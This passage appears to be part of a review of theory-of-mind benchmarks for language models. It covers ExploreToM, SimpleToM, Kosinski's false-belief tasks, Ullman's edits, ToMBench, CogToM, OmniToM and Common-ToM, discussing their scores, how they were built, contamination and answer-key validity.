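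Sclar and colleagues tested whether such stories are hard only because of one model's quirks by giving each model the stories built against the others. Much of the difficulty evidently carries over. GPT-4o scored 68% on the stories built against Llama 3.1 70B, and Llama scored 60% on those built against GPT-4o, compared with 57% on those built against itself.

A low score on ExploreToM may reflect a failure to follow the story's events more than a failure to reason about minds. About half the questions have an answer on which all the characters would agree, so a model can answer them just by following the events. GPT-4o scored 37% on these and 58% on questions where the characters' beliefs differ. Sclar and colleagues conclude that models lack a prerequisite for theory of mind, the ability to keep track of the facts.

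These scores also come from bare plots, with one sentence per action. A language model can rewrite the plots as more natural prose, but this introduces ambiguity. In a check of 100 questions of each kind, a human reader agreed with the answer key on 99% of the questions about bare plots and 89% of those about rewritten stories. Sclar and colleagues therefore used the rewritten stories only as training data.

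As training data, ExploreToM had uneven effects. Sclar and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 79,700 examples and tested it on older benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 68% | 95% |
| Hi-ToM | 30% | 59% |
| BigToM | 75% | 81% |
| FANToM, all questions in a set | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The 27-point gain on ToMi is large, but ToMi's actions are a subset of those the model was trained on. The model did not improve on FANToM, which has a different format. Sclar and colleagues attribute this to FANToM's conversations being much longer than their training examples. They may be right, but the results don't show whether the model learned to reason about beliefs or mainly got better at stories like those it was trained on.

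The gain on ToMi also depended on having enough training stories in which beliefs differed. When the program combined ToMi's three actions at random, at least 78% of the stories contained no such difference. Sclar and colleagues suspect that ordinary text, such as news articles, seldom requires readers to track conflicting beliefs either. If so, anyone building a benchmark from naturally occurring text has to search for passages that require it.

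### SimpleToM: from awareness to behaviour and judgment

A model can state correctly what someone knows and then ignore it. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, test for this with two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model answers three questions:

1. Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? (No.)
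2. Will she pay for the chips or report the mould? (Pay.)
3. She paid for them. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

Four language models wrote 3,600 stories based on ten kinds of situation, such as hidden flaws in second-hand goods. The stories avoid words like "sees" and "notices", so a model has to infer, for example, that nobody can see into a closed can. Gu and colleagues kept a story only if three crowdworkers all approved every part of it, which left 1,147.

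| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

Guessing would give 50% in each column. GPT-4o's 15.3% on judgment is far below that, which suggests it usually judges people like Mary as if they knew what the reader knows. In another story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. It made the same mistake when told to think step by step, because its reasoning never considered whether the neighbour knew about the snake.

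High awareness scores may not show understanding, because the main character is unaware in every story and a model that always answered no would score 100%. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, scored 92% on awareness but only 22% on behaviour, which looks more like a habit of answering no than like understanding. Stories in which Mary spots the mould would reveal this habit, as the true-belief version does for the Sally-Anne task.

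The low scores on the other two questions still reflect real failures, though reminders can reduce them. When Gu and colleagues included Claude 3.5 Sonnet's own answer about awareness in the prompt, its score rose from 67% to 97% on behaviour and from 25% to 84% on judgment. GPT-4o also improved, but reached only 42% on judgment.

Chung and colleagues ran a similar experiment with Jev, a model that only chooses among supplied options. Adding the awareness question, without an answer, raised its accuracy on behaviour from 65% to 80.5%. Models can often use a fact about someone's knowledge once a prompt draws attention to it, but they are weaker at recognising unprompted that the fact matters.

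### Other benchmarks and recent scores

The method has spread to other kinds of mental state. OpenToM gives its characters personalities and preferences, and asks about their feelings as well as the location of objects. DynToM follows characters through a series of connected scenes and asks how their mental states change. In ToMATO, language models play the characters in a conversation and also write out the characters' private thoughts, which supply the questions and answers.

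Chung and colleagues tested recent models on parts of five of these benchmarks in October 2026:

| Model | BigToM | FANToM | SimpleToM | OpenToM | ToMATO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 89.2% | 79.6% | 59.1% | 60.0% | 83.6% |
| GPT-3.5 (2023 version) | 86.9% | 77.6% | 55.2% | 61.8% | 81.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, low reasoning effort | 85.1% | 72.2% | 49.7% | 57.6% | 81.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 84.5% | 61.8% | 67.0% | 60.2% | 66.8% |

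Guessing gives 50% on the first three benchmarks, which have two options per question here, and 25% on ToMATO, which has four. As with ToMi, a model from 2023 matches or beats much newer ones, and the same doubts about the test conditions apply.

*Mind the Perspective* (2026) reports much higher scores with a different method, in which models work through a story recursively from the characters' perspectives. With each question scored separately, its best results were 99.5% on 400 forward-belief questions from BigToM and 97.5% on 324 belief questions from FANToM.

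Researchers disagree about whether longer reasoning has the same effect. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* compares published results and finds the clearest advantage for reasoning models on FANToM. It suggests this is because one wrong answer fails a whole set of questions, so a more consistent model scores much higher without reasoning about minds in any new way. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, by contrast, finds that reasoning models generally do no better than others on theory-of-mind tasks, and that limiting the length of their reasoning improves their scores.

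### The case for and against model-written text

Circularity seems to be a minor problem for BigToM, even though GPT-4 both writes the stories and takes the test. Gandhi and colleagues argue that writing a story is easier than answering questions about it, because the writer sets out the whole chain of events, while the test-taker has to infer a missing link. GPT-4's score of 40% on backward-belief questions about its own stories supports this. The researchers also had Claude 2 write a set of items. GPT-4 outscored Claude 2 on these and did about as well as on its own items.

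The objection to the stories' style is harder to answer. Gu and colleagues complain that BigToM's stories constantly state what people notice, which shows a model which details matter and can be unrealistic. In one story, a man showing a documentary with a projector fails to notice a power cut. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that BigToM's sentences resemble one another and suggest having a model paraphrase them. SimpleToM's stories come from several models and avoid verbs of perception, but they all follow the same two-sentence pattern.

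Models also bring social assumptions from their training data into the stories they write, including stereotypes about jobs and behavior. Gandhi and colleagues point out that human writers have biases too, and that researchers can give a model detailed instructions to counter them. This is reasonable, but their rating study did not test whether such instructions work. One model's assumptions can appear in all 5,000 items, whereas a crowd of human writers would at least differ in theirs.

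The range of situations is narrow as well. Each BigToM story has one main character and one unexpected event, FANToM has small talk among people who have just met, and ExploreToM's characters often act without any particular goal. SimpleToM covers more of everyday life, and its human checks make its answer key more trustworthy than BigToM's. But requiring three people to agree on everything removes stories that sensible readers would interpret differently, and such disagreements are common when people try to work out what someone else is thinking.

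## Test items written by hand, from psychologists' vignettes to ToMBench

Psychologists were writing theory-of-mind stories by hand decades before language models could be tested on them. Human writers can cover sarcasm, tactless remarks and disappointing presents, which ToMi's generator can't, and they often notice a muddled answer before it reaches the answer key. But writing is slow, so these tests tend to be short, and the famous ones are easy to find on the internet, where companies collect their training data.

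### Kosinski's 40 false-belief tasks

A bag is full of popcorn, but its label reads "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before and can't see into it. She reads the label, so she should believe the bag contains chocolate. Psychologists call this an unexpected-contents task. As in the Sally-Anne task, the character has a false belief, but here it comes from a misleading container rather than from an object being moved while the character is away.

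In *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks*, Kosinski (2024) tested 11 models on 20 tasks of this type and 20 of the Sally-Anne type. Because the published versions might have been in GPT-3.5's training data, he had research assistants write new ones. The assistants did not know his hypothesis, so they could not slant the stories towards it.

Each task has eight short stories. One is about a character with a false belief, and three are closely matched controls in which the character's belief is correct. The other four are reversed copies in which, for instance, the popcorn and the chocolate change places. Kosinski counted a task as solved only if a model answered all 16 prompts about these stories correctly. A model that got 98% of the prompts right, with its errors scattered at random, would solve only 72% of the tasks.

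GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, while GPT-3.5 and an older model, text-davinci-003, each solved 20%. Kosinski likened GPT-4's score to that of six-year-olds in past studies, but the comparison is rough because those children answered different items under different scoring rules.

The controls seem to have made a large difference. Jones, Trott and Bergen (2024), in *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory*, cite scores from an early version of Kosinski's study, in which text-davinci-003 got 90% and GPT-4 got 95%. Those scores fell to 20% and 75%, most likely because of the stricter rule. If so, text-davinci-003 had mostly been giving the false-belief answer whether or not the character was mistaken.

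### Ullman's eight edits

Ullman (2023) quickly replied to that early version in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. The paper took two stories from it that GPT-3.5 had answered correctly and made small edits that should have changed the answer. One story was about Sam's bag. In the other, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, Mark moves the cat to a box, and John comes back. The table shows how much probability GPT-3.5 still gave to the old answer, which was now wrong.

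| Edit | Old answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | chocolate | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | chocolate | 98% |
| A friend Sam believes has told her it holds popcorn | chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | chocolate | 87% |
| Both of the cat's containers are transparent | first container | 94% |
| The cat sits on the containers, and John looks around | first container | 97% |
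| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | first container | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | first container | 99% |

In the version with a transparent bag, Sam can see the popcorn, so the label shouldn't mislead her. A model that had learned only that characters in such stories believe the label would answer the original correctly and this version incorrectly, as GPT-3.5 did.

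A different prompt about the same transparent bag, ending "She loves eating", gave a different result. GPT-3.5 favoured popcorn, with a probability of 58%. Ullman had first reported a failure on this prompt too, but traced the error to a stray double space in the text. If a double space can reverse the result, a single prompt is weak evidence for either side.

Ullman argues that a few failures can matter more than a high average. Nobody should credit a machine with 99% of multiplication if it answers a hundred problems like 5 × 5 correctly but can't do 213 × 261, because it has probably memorised the easy answers. The argument is sound if the hard items are fair, but some of Ullman's are not. His edited cat stories keep the original statement that John doesn't know what happened while he was away. In the version where Mark phones to tell John about the move, a careful reader could take that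 statement to mean that John never learned of it.

Ullman's edits also covered only two of Kosinski's 40 tasks, as a reply quoted in *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* points out. Shapira and colleagues (2023) answered that objection in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. According to Jones and colleagues, Shapira's team tested 15 models on six tasks and found none robust. The team also applied Ullman's edits to more of Kosinski's stories. When the container was transparent, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each answered correctly only 18.8% of the time, so the failure was not limited to one story or one model.

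### What else the transparent bag tests

Bloom and German pointed out that a false-belief task takes more than an understanding of belief, and this is also true of the edited versions. To answer correctly, a reader has to know that people can see through transparent plastic, that someone reading a label is facing the container, and that she will recognise what she sees. Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, spelled out these steps one at a time in 14 stories and ran each story 20 times. Their question had two options, so random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

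| Wording added to the story | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 22% | 20% |
| … and anyone can see inside it | 19% | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| … and recognizes what the label says | not tested | 27% |
| … and visualizes what is inside | not tested | 56% |
| … and recognizes what is inside | 54% | 90% |

Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, suggest that such errors arise because a language model has never seen a transparent bag. The second row of the table makes this unlikely, since telling the models that anyone could see inside did not help. Stating that the character recognized the contents did help GPT-4.

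Pi and colleagues conclude that the models do more than match patterns but fall short of a robust theory of mind. Their results support the second claim better than the first. A sentence saying that she recognizes what is inside comes close to stating her belief, so GPT-4's 90% mainly shows that it could use a belief once it had been given one. The altered items do test other reasoning, but the missing step in this case was working out what someone knows from what they can see. Pi and colleagues acknowledge that this is part of theory of mind, so a test of theory of mind ought to include it.

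A better reason for caution is that people fail these items too. Ullman did not test his edited stories on people, but Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave similar ones to 757 participants in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, and the participants failed half of them. A model's failure on an edited story is hard to interpret without knowing how people do on the same wording.

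Success is hard to interpret as well. Kosinski argued that either models that pass have a theory of mind or the tests do not measure it. Ullman rejects both options. He thinks a test can be valid for children but not for machines, because we have separate reasons to believe that children don't solve it by absorbing vast amounts of text. On this view, matching people's behaviour is not enough if the computation behind it differs. Jones and colleagues reply that people are also sensitive to statistical patterns in language and might be exploiting the same cues.

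Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, examined the computation inside Qwen2.5-14B, an open model that passes false-belief tasks. They found a group of attention heads (components that carry information from one part of a text to another) that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. The same pattern appeared when the outdated representation was a photograph, as in the task Leslie used to separate belief from memory. Passing a false-belief test may therefore depend partly on a general ability to notice mismatches, although Sahin and colleagues do not rule out additional mechanisms specific to beliefs.

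### Five tests and a tactless remark

False belief is a small part of what psychologists test. Strachan and colleagues gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B five established tests, 15 times each, and compared the models with about 50 people per test. In the hinting task, test-takers infer what a speaker wants but doesn't say directly, and in the strange stories they explain why a character says something that isn't literally true.

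| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | same as people | same as people | same as people |
| Irony | better | worse | worse |
| Hinting | better | same as people | worse |
| Strange stories | better | same as people | worse |
| Faux pas | worse | worse | better |

Four of the tests were already public, so Strachan and colleagues wrote new items with the same logic but different content. GPT-4 did about as well on the new items as on the old ones. Keller and Eisenmann report the criticism that GPT-4 may have memorised the wording of the old tests. That would not have helped with the new items, though GPT-4 might still have learned how such stories usually go.

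The last row, for the faux pas test, is unusual. A faux pas is a remark that hurts someone because the speaker doesn't know something. In one story, Jill has just moved house and put up new curtains. Her friend Lisa comes round, calls the curtains horrible and hopes Jill will buy some new ones. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. The answer is no, as it is in every story on this test.

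GPT-4 correctly said that Jill would be hurt, but usually replied that the story didn't make clear what Lisa knew. Of 349 responses from the two GPT models, only two said that the speaker knew. Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations: GPT-4 could not infer what Lisa knew, it could not choose between the possibilities, or it inferred which was likelier but did not commit to an answer. They then asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or that she didn't. GPT-4 answered every item correctly, which supports the third explanation and implies that the original scoring had counted excessive caution as a failure to understand.

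Llama 2's perfect score in all but one run was misleading in the opposite way. Further variations showed that it probably just tended to say that characters were ignorant. A model with that habit does well on a test where the answer is always no, as it would on SimpleToM's awareness question. Both mistakes come from the answer key, which skilled psychologists wrote for people, who seldom answer every question with "no" or "it is unclear".

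### EPITOME: comparing models and people task by task

Jones and colleagues assembled six experiments from psychology under the name EPITOME. The first row of the table, for example, comes from 12 basic passages with 16 versions each. The versions vary whether the character knows about the move, which location the passage mentions first and which it mentions last. As a result, the rule based on the order of the containers, which does well on ToMi, doesn't work here. The model in the table, text-davinci-002, was the best of the five they tested. The other four were plain GPT-3 models of increasing size.

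| Task | What the reader has to work out | GPT-3 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Where a character thinks an object is | 74% | 83% |
| Recursive mindreading | Mental states nested up to seven deep | 73% | 84% |
| Short story | Feelings and motives in a Hemingway story | 62% | 46% |
| Strange stories | Why a character says something not literally true | 83% | 86% |
| Indirect requests | Whether "it's cold in here" is a request | 50% | 63% |
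| Scalar implicature, two versions | What "some" or a number implies, given what the speaker has checked | 25%, 45% | 59%, 73% |

In the request task, the speaker sometimes knows that the heater is broken, in which case the remark is probably a complaint. People were less likely to call it a request when the speaker knew. GPT-3 called every remark a request, so it showed no sensitivity to the speaker's knowledge, even though its score of 50% was not statistically significantly different from people's 63%.

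Premack and Woodruff proposed that people can manage only about four steps of recursive mindreading. People's results on a recursive mindreading task challenge that limit. When choosing between two possible continuations of a story, they did better than chance at all seven levels of nesting. GPT-3 fell to chance beyond the fifth level, but did not show this decline on equally nested questions about facts.

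Jones and colleagues also found that GPT-3's predictions could not account for the pattern of human answers on the four tasks that varied what a character knew or believed. In the false-belief task, for example, people's answers still depended on whether the character had seen the move after the analysis controlled for GPT-3's predictions. This is stronger evidence of a difference between GPT-3 and people than the nine-point gap in accuracy.

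In EPITOME's false-belief task, Jones and colleagues excluded 513 of 1,156 participants who failed a check that they had followed the story, which they acknowledge may inflate the human average. They avoided models trained on human feedback because they wanted to know whether exposure to language alone was enough. EPITOME's model scores are therefore of little use for judging current chatbots, but later studies can reuse its human data.

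### Why published items go stale

Publishing a test risks contamination, since later models may train on its items and on papers that explain them. Ullman declined to turn his edits into a benchmark for that reason, and apologised in a footnote because his own paper was probably helping future models too. Pi and colleagues, and Keller and Eisenmann, have since described the transparent container along with its solution, so a new model that answers it correctly may have trained on a description of it.

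Having seen similar items can help a model even if it hasn't seen the exact one. Van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Performance of 11 State-of-the-Art models vs. Children Aged 7-10*, used three versions of each classic test: the original, a copy with new names and objects, and a new scenario that kept only the phenomenon, such as irony or second-order false belief. They placed Kosinski's tasks in the second category. Keller and Eisenmann summarise the results, noting that large models such as GPT-4 passed the original second-order story but did not always pass the rewritten ones.

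Checks for contamination are useful but cannot rule it out. Jones and colleagues found no sign of EPITOME's existing materials in GPT-3's training data. They excluded human participants who had already read the Hemingway story, but there is no equivalent way to be sure that a model has never encountered the story or an essay about it.

Any fixed test has this problem, but it is worse for hand-written tests because a team of writers may need months to replace a used set of items.

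### SocialIQa and ToMBench: writing for breadth

Crowdworkers can write many items by hand, as they did for SocialIQa (2019), a set of multiple-choice questions about how people react to everyday events. Jones and colleagues cite scores of 55% for GPT-3 and 84% for people, though the human baseline came from only three people. The writing is a weakness, since raters in BigToM's comparison found SocialIQa's answers much less clear than those of the model-written stories.

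Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) wrote the items in *ToMBench* themselves after being trained by psychologists. They avoided existing tests because models had probably seen them. Many of their ideas came from posts on sites such as Reddit and Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, including threads about hints that people had picked up on. ToMBench has 2,860 questions about 1,584 stories, covering eight classic tasks and 31 of the abilities in the ATOMS list. The researchers left out percepts, which they thought required pictures. Belief accounts for 31% of the questions and non-literal communication for 26%, so the range is much wider than in ToMi.

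In one ToMBench story, Mike wins a piano competition and his brother praises him. The first question asks what emotion Mike is likely to show, and the answer is pride. The second says he feels guilty and asks why. The wrong options are that he was forced to learn the piano, that he made a mistake others might discover, and that he worries the prize money won't buy a new piano. The correct answer is that his brother works very hard, with no free time, to pay for the lessons. All four options contain something unpleasant, so a reader can't rule any out on that basis, but only the correct one explains guilt.

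ToMBench's writers worked in Chinese. A second person answered each question, and the two discussed any disagreement, bringing in a third person if necessary. GPT-4 then translated the items into English without seeing the answers, and the team checked the translations. Agreement reached 99.4%, but only after discussion, so it doesn't show how often independent readers would choose the same answer. The human baseline is a better guide, since twenty graduate students, who completed the Chinese version between them, chose the keyed answer on about 85% of the questions.

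GPT-4 scored 75% on ToMBench. It beat the students on false belief, and Chen, Wu and colleagues attribute this to the many similar, formulaic stories in its training data. The ToMBench items were new in 2024, but the researchers planned to release them publicly, and OmniToM has already reused the stories.

### CogToM: human designs, model-written items

CogToM covers more ground than any of these. Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *CogToM*, adapted or invented 46 tasks, with 8,513 questions in both Chinese and English. They describe the items as annotated and verified by human experts, with 49 people involved. That is accurate, but people did not write most of the items. For 44 of the tasks, the process went as follows:

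1. The researchers wrote a set of five to ten examples for each task, based mainly on psychological tests, along with a specification.
2. GPT-5.1 used these to generate 75 to 150 Chinese scenes per task, with questions and answers.
3. Members of the team checked the format and variety, and sent weak batches back.
4. Two trained graduate students, from a group of 42, independently answered each question and flagged problems.
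5. Another reviewer settled disagreements, including those between the students and GPT-5.1, and revised or removed faulty items.

A translation program then produced the English version, which the team checked. GPT-5.1 could not handle the other two tasks. For one, a researcher kept the model's scenes but corrected the numbers and answer options. The other asks what a scene looks like from someone else's position, and a script made its items by putting new nouns into five existing examples. CogToM is therefore mostly model-written and partly templated, so by origin it belongs with SimpleToM more than with ToMBench.

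The checking exposed problems in some tasks. On questions about how to persuade someone, the students always agreed with each other but matched GPT-5.1's answer only 83% of the time. On questions about characters who know an object through only one of their senses, the students agreed with each other 71% of the time, and the final reviewer found defects in 28% of the questions. Several other tasks had no defects.

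Tong and colleagues tested 22 models. The best, including GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, scored over 80%, and the Llama 2 models scored about 50%. GPT-5.1 may have had an advantage because it wrote the questions, although the reviewers had corrected its answers and an open Qwen model did about as well.

The median score on percepts was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Tong and colleagues take this as a sign that models struggle with perception while doing well on emotions, the reverse of how children develop. But the category contains only two tasks, and the script that swapped nouns supplied 300 of its 500 questions. Those 300 are variations on five examples and did not go through the two-student check. The models also had to give a letter without reasoning first, which is a severe restriction on a task that requires mentally rotating a scene.

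Stronger evidence for the reversal comes from the task of judging whether someone who hasn't looked can know what is there. Under the no-reasoning rule, GPT-5.1 scored 62% on this task and 96% on stories about people hiding their feelings.

CogToM also provides indirect evidence that tests become less useful as they become familiar. Average scores clustered between 90% and 100% on tasks that earlier benchmarks had used, but were below 60% on many questions from newly introduced tasks. Familiarity could explain the gap, but the new tasks may also simply be harder or less clear.

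### OmniToM: what a single final answer hides

All of these tests score a model's conclusions. OmniToM, which reuses 895 of ToMBench's stories, instead scores the model's account of each character's beliefs. In one story, Xiao Hong wants to move into her colleague Xiao Li's bigger office. The model lists the facts and then each person's beliefs, such as Xiao Hong's belief that Xiao Li might swap offices if she persuades him. In a second stage, the model labels beliefs from the answer key in seven ways, including whether each belief is true, who has access to the information, and whether the belief is stated or implied.

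Bawatneh and colleagues compared these lists with the same models' answers to the original ToMBench questions. They scored the lists with F1, a measure out of 100 that rises when a list includes beliefs in the answer key and falls when it adds others.

| Model | ToMBench questions | Lists of beliefs (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.7% | 61.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.3% | 55.8 |
| Mistral Large | 73.5% | 53.5 |
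| Llama 3.3 70B | 71.3% | 47.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 54.0% | 58.0 |

Gemma 3 ranked last of nine models on the questions but second on the lists. Some models answered every question about a story correctly but listed an absent character as knowing what had happened while she was away. Memorised answers to ToMBench would not help much with the lists, so published stories still have some use in the new format.

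Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 78 on the facts of the stories but only 53 on characters' first-order beliefs. Models were also weak at labelling who had access to a piece of information. The best reached 75%, compared with 50% for always choosing the most common label. Bawatneh and colleagues conclude that models follow the events of a story better than they track which events each character knows about.

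The absolute scores depend heavily on the models used to write the answer key and judge the matches. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the key, and on the 21 stories that people had annotated, its lists scored only 73 against theirs. So a model that scores 62 against Claude's key is not necessarily missing more than a third of what a human reader would find. GPT-5 judged which beliefs matched, and when Bawatneh and colleagues replaced it with Llama 3.3, scores rose by 14 to 19 points. The gap between fact and belief scores is somewhat more reliable, because the same key and judge apply to both, but Claude's key is probably also less reliable on beliefs than on facts.

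## Common-ToM: beliefs in recorded telephone calls

Soubki and colleagues built Common-ToM from recorded telephone calls and describe it as the first theory-of-mind dataset based on naturally occurring spoken dialogue. The calls come from CALLHOME, a collection of 120 unscripted conversations between close friends or relatives who could talk about anything they liked. ToMBench's writers could decide how Mike felt after his piano competition because they had invented him, but the callers in Common-ToM were real people who left no record of what they believed, so others had to work it out from the conversation.

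### Common ground

Common ground is what people in a conversation believe they share. A caller who says "she finally sold it" assumes that her friend knows what "she" and "it" refer to. Clark and Schaefer (1989) argue in *Contributing to Discourse* that people add to common ground step by step. For each utterance, the speaker and the listener try to establish a mutual belief that the listener has understood it well enough for current purposes.

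Philosophers sometimes treat common ground as a single set of beliefs that both people hold. Cognitive scientists more often treat it as each person's own belief about what the two of them accept. Soubki and colleagues use the second definition because it allows the two people's versions to differ. For example, if Ana mishears Ben, she may think they agreed to meet on Tuesday while he thinks they agreed on Thursday. A single shared set could not represent her mistake.

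Common ground, defined this way, requires theory of mind. If Ana takes it to be common ground that there is a meeting on Tuesday, she believes there is one, believes that Ben believes it too, and believes that Ben thinks she believes it. Soubki and colleagues think people work out these nested beliefs when needed, slowly and with some mistakes, rather than holding them all in mind at once.

In ToMi and FANToM, characters' beliefs differ because somebody missed an event. Two people on the phone usually hear the same words, but their beliefs can differ when one asks about something only the other knows, or when one misunderstands the other.

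### From four calls to 7,374 questions

Soubki and colleagues started with four calls that Markowska, Taghizadeh and colleagues (2023) had annotated in *Finding Common Ground*. The annotators broke each turn into propositions, replacing pronouns with the speakers' letters. From "I thought I was going to get to see everybody", they extracted three propositions: "A thought A was going to get to see everybody", "A was going to get to see everybody", and "A got to see everybody". They then labelled each speaker's belief about each proposition and its place in that speaker's common ground.

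| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| CT+ | The speaker certainly believes it. |
| PS | The speaker possibly believes it. |
| CT- | The speaker certainly believes it is false. |
| NB | The speaker expresses no belief about it. |
| JA | It has just entered the common ground. |
| IN | It was already in the common ground. |
| RT | One speaker raised it and the other rejected it. |

Soubki and colleagues added the label NA for propositions that have no common-ground label yet. For each proposition, a program then selected the moment when the proposition came up and any later moment when a label changed. It wrote 18 yes/no questions for each moment, one for each combination of three orders of belief, two starting speakers and three levels of certainty. A third-order question asks, for example, whether A believes that B believes that A believes something is "possibly true".

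Both callers certainly believe and accept most of the propositions. Soubki and colleagues found these uninteresting and kept only 10% of them. That left 7,374 questions. The training set has 5,270 questions from three calls, and the test set has 2,104 from the fourth call.

Rules determine the answers. A first-order answer is "yes" if the question matches the speaker's label, and a speaker who is certain of something also counts as believing it is "possibly true". Higher-order answers also depend on common ground. If A treats something as common ground and B's label for it is CT+, A counts as believing that B believes it is certainly true. The rules therefore assume that once two people accept something, each knows how sure the other is.

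### "B is now not smoking"

In one call, A asks, "And now are you not smoking?" and B replies, "No. I am smoking." The benchmark's proposition is "B is now not smoking", which B knows from the start to be false.

| | When A asks | After B replies |
|---|---|---|
| A's belief | NB | CT- |
| B's belief | CT- | CT- |
| Common ground, for each speaker | NA | RT |
| First order: is A certain that the proposition is false? | No | Yes |
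| Second order: does B think A is certain that it is false? | No | Yes |

The first-order answer changes because A learns that B smokes, and the second-order answer changes because B can now assume that A knows this.

Markowska and colleagues explain why annotators must wait for the reply before assigning the common-ground label. Their example is a similar exchange in which A asks, "So you've been leading the life of Reilly huh?" and B says no. An annotator can read ahead and work out what B already believed when A asked. But A doesn't know it yet, and B knows that A doesn't, so they have no common ground on the question until B answers.

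The language models were also given later dialogue, since their prompts included five utterances before the relevant one and five after it. When a test question is about the moment A asks B something, the prompt may include B's reply, but the model has to answer as if A has not heard it. This resembles a false-belief task, since the model has information that A lacks.

One of the published rules seems wrong. Under it, when A asks the question, B already believes that A believes that B believes the proposition is false. But A would be unlikely to ask if the answer were already clear. Soubki and colleagues' counts of label combinations suggest that this rule could affect at most 18 questions, too few to change the scores much.

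### The 2024 scores

| | First order | Second order | Third order | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 85.0% | 80.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| ReCoG | 70.4% | 71.3% | 71.2% | 71.0% |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 64.8% | 63.9% | 63.2% | 64.0% |
| GPT-4 | 65.5% | 62.5% | 62.1% | 63.4% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 63.3% | 60.5% | 58.0% | 60.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.7% | 57.7% | 53.0% | 57.0% |

ReCoG is Soubki and colleagues' own system. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are the June 2023 versions, so the table shows what models could do then.

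The human baseline comes from two graduate students who answered 30 questions each, so its margin of error is about 10 points either way. GPT-4 scores below that range, and ReCoG scores at its edge. The apparent decline in human accuracy with each order of belief is even less certain, because it rests on 17, 16 and 15 correct answers out of 20.

A score in the low 60s, like GPT-4's, is also weak evidence that a model is tracking anyone's beliefs, because a simple rule could come close to it. Always answering "no" would score 54% on the test call. A slightly better rule answers "yes" whenever the question contains "possibly" and "no" otherwise. Based on the counts of label combinations, this rule would be right about 64% of the time across all four calls, though probably less often on the test call, where "possibly" labels are rarer.

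The word "possibly" can also mislead a sensible reader. Saying that someone believes something is "possibly true" ordinarily suggests that they are unsure, but the correct answer in the key is "yes" even when they are certain. About 15% of all the questions depend on this convention, which the models' prompt did not explain. Both the models and the students may have answered some questions incorrectly because of it.

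### What ReCoG adds

ReCoG first uses a small language model, FLAN-T5, to predict each speaker's belief label. It then applies one set of rules to convert those labels into common-ground labels, and another to convert all the labels into "yes" or "no". The second set of rules also produced the answer key, so the convention about "possibly" is built into ReCoG. Its 71% score therefore mainly measures how well it predicts the labels.

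Soubki and colleagues conclude that models need an explicit representation of beliefs and common ground to interact naturally. A fairer test of that idea is to train the same small model directly on the questions, without the labels or rules. Soubki and Rambow (2025) did this in *Machine Theory of Mind Needs Machine Validation*, and the model scored 67.5%, averaged over three runs. The two experiments used different training settings, so the remaining 3.5-point gap is only a rough estimate of how much the explicit representation helps.

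Published Common-ToM scores for chatbots newer than GPT-4 are hard to find. Soubki and Rambow tested only small models, because they wanted to see how easily a model could learn each benchmark's patterns. BERT and GPT-2, two much older models, scored about 58% on Common-ToM after training. The average score for these two models and FLAN-T5 was over 90% on BigToM and 100% on SimpleToM's questions about awareness and judgment.

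Common-ToM evidently has fewer patterns that are easy to learn, but part of the difference comes from how the tests work. SimpleToM's awareness question always has the answer "no", so a trained model can hardly fail it. BigToM's training and test stories share a template, whereas Common-ToM trains models on three calls and tests them on another. In a survey of 16 theory-of-mind studies, Soubki and Rambow saw no sign that scores depended strongly on whether people or models had produced the material, so natural speech may not be what makes Common-ToM hard.

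### Consistent answers

Fine-tuning raised Mistral's accuracy only from 60.6% to 64.0%, but it raised the share of propositions on which the model answered every question correctly from 20% to 61%. If every proposition had the same number of questions, the fine-tuned model would have averaged only about 8% on the remaining propositions, so it was getting either nearly all of a proposition's questions right or nearly all of them wrong.

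Fine-tuning also raised the correlation between the model's first-order and third-order accuracy across propositions, from 0.20 to 0.93. Soubki and colleagues take this to mean that the model before fine-tuning reached its correct answers in a very different way from both the fine-tuned model and people. They had too few human answers to measure people's consistency on Common-ToM, so they based the comparison with people on the high human consistency reported for FANToM.

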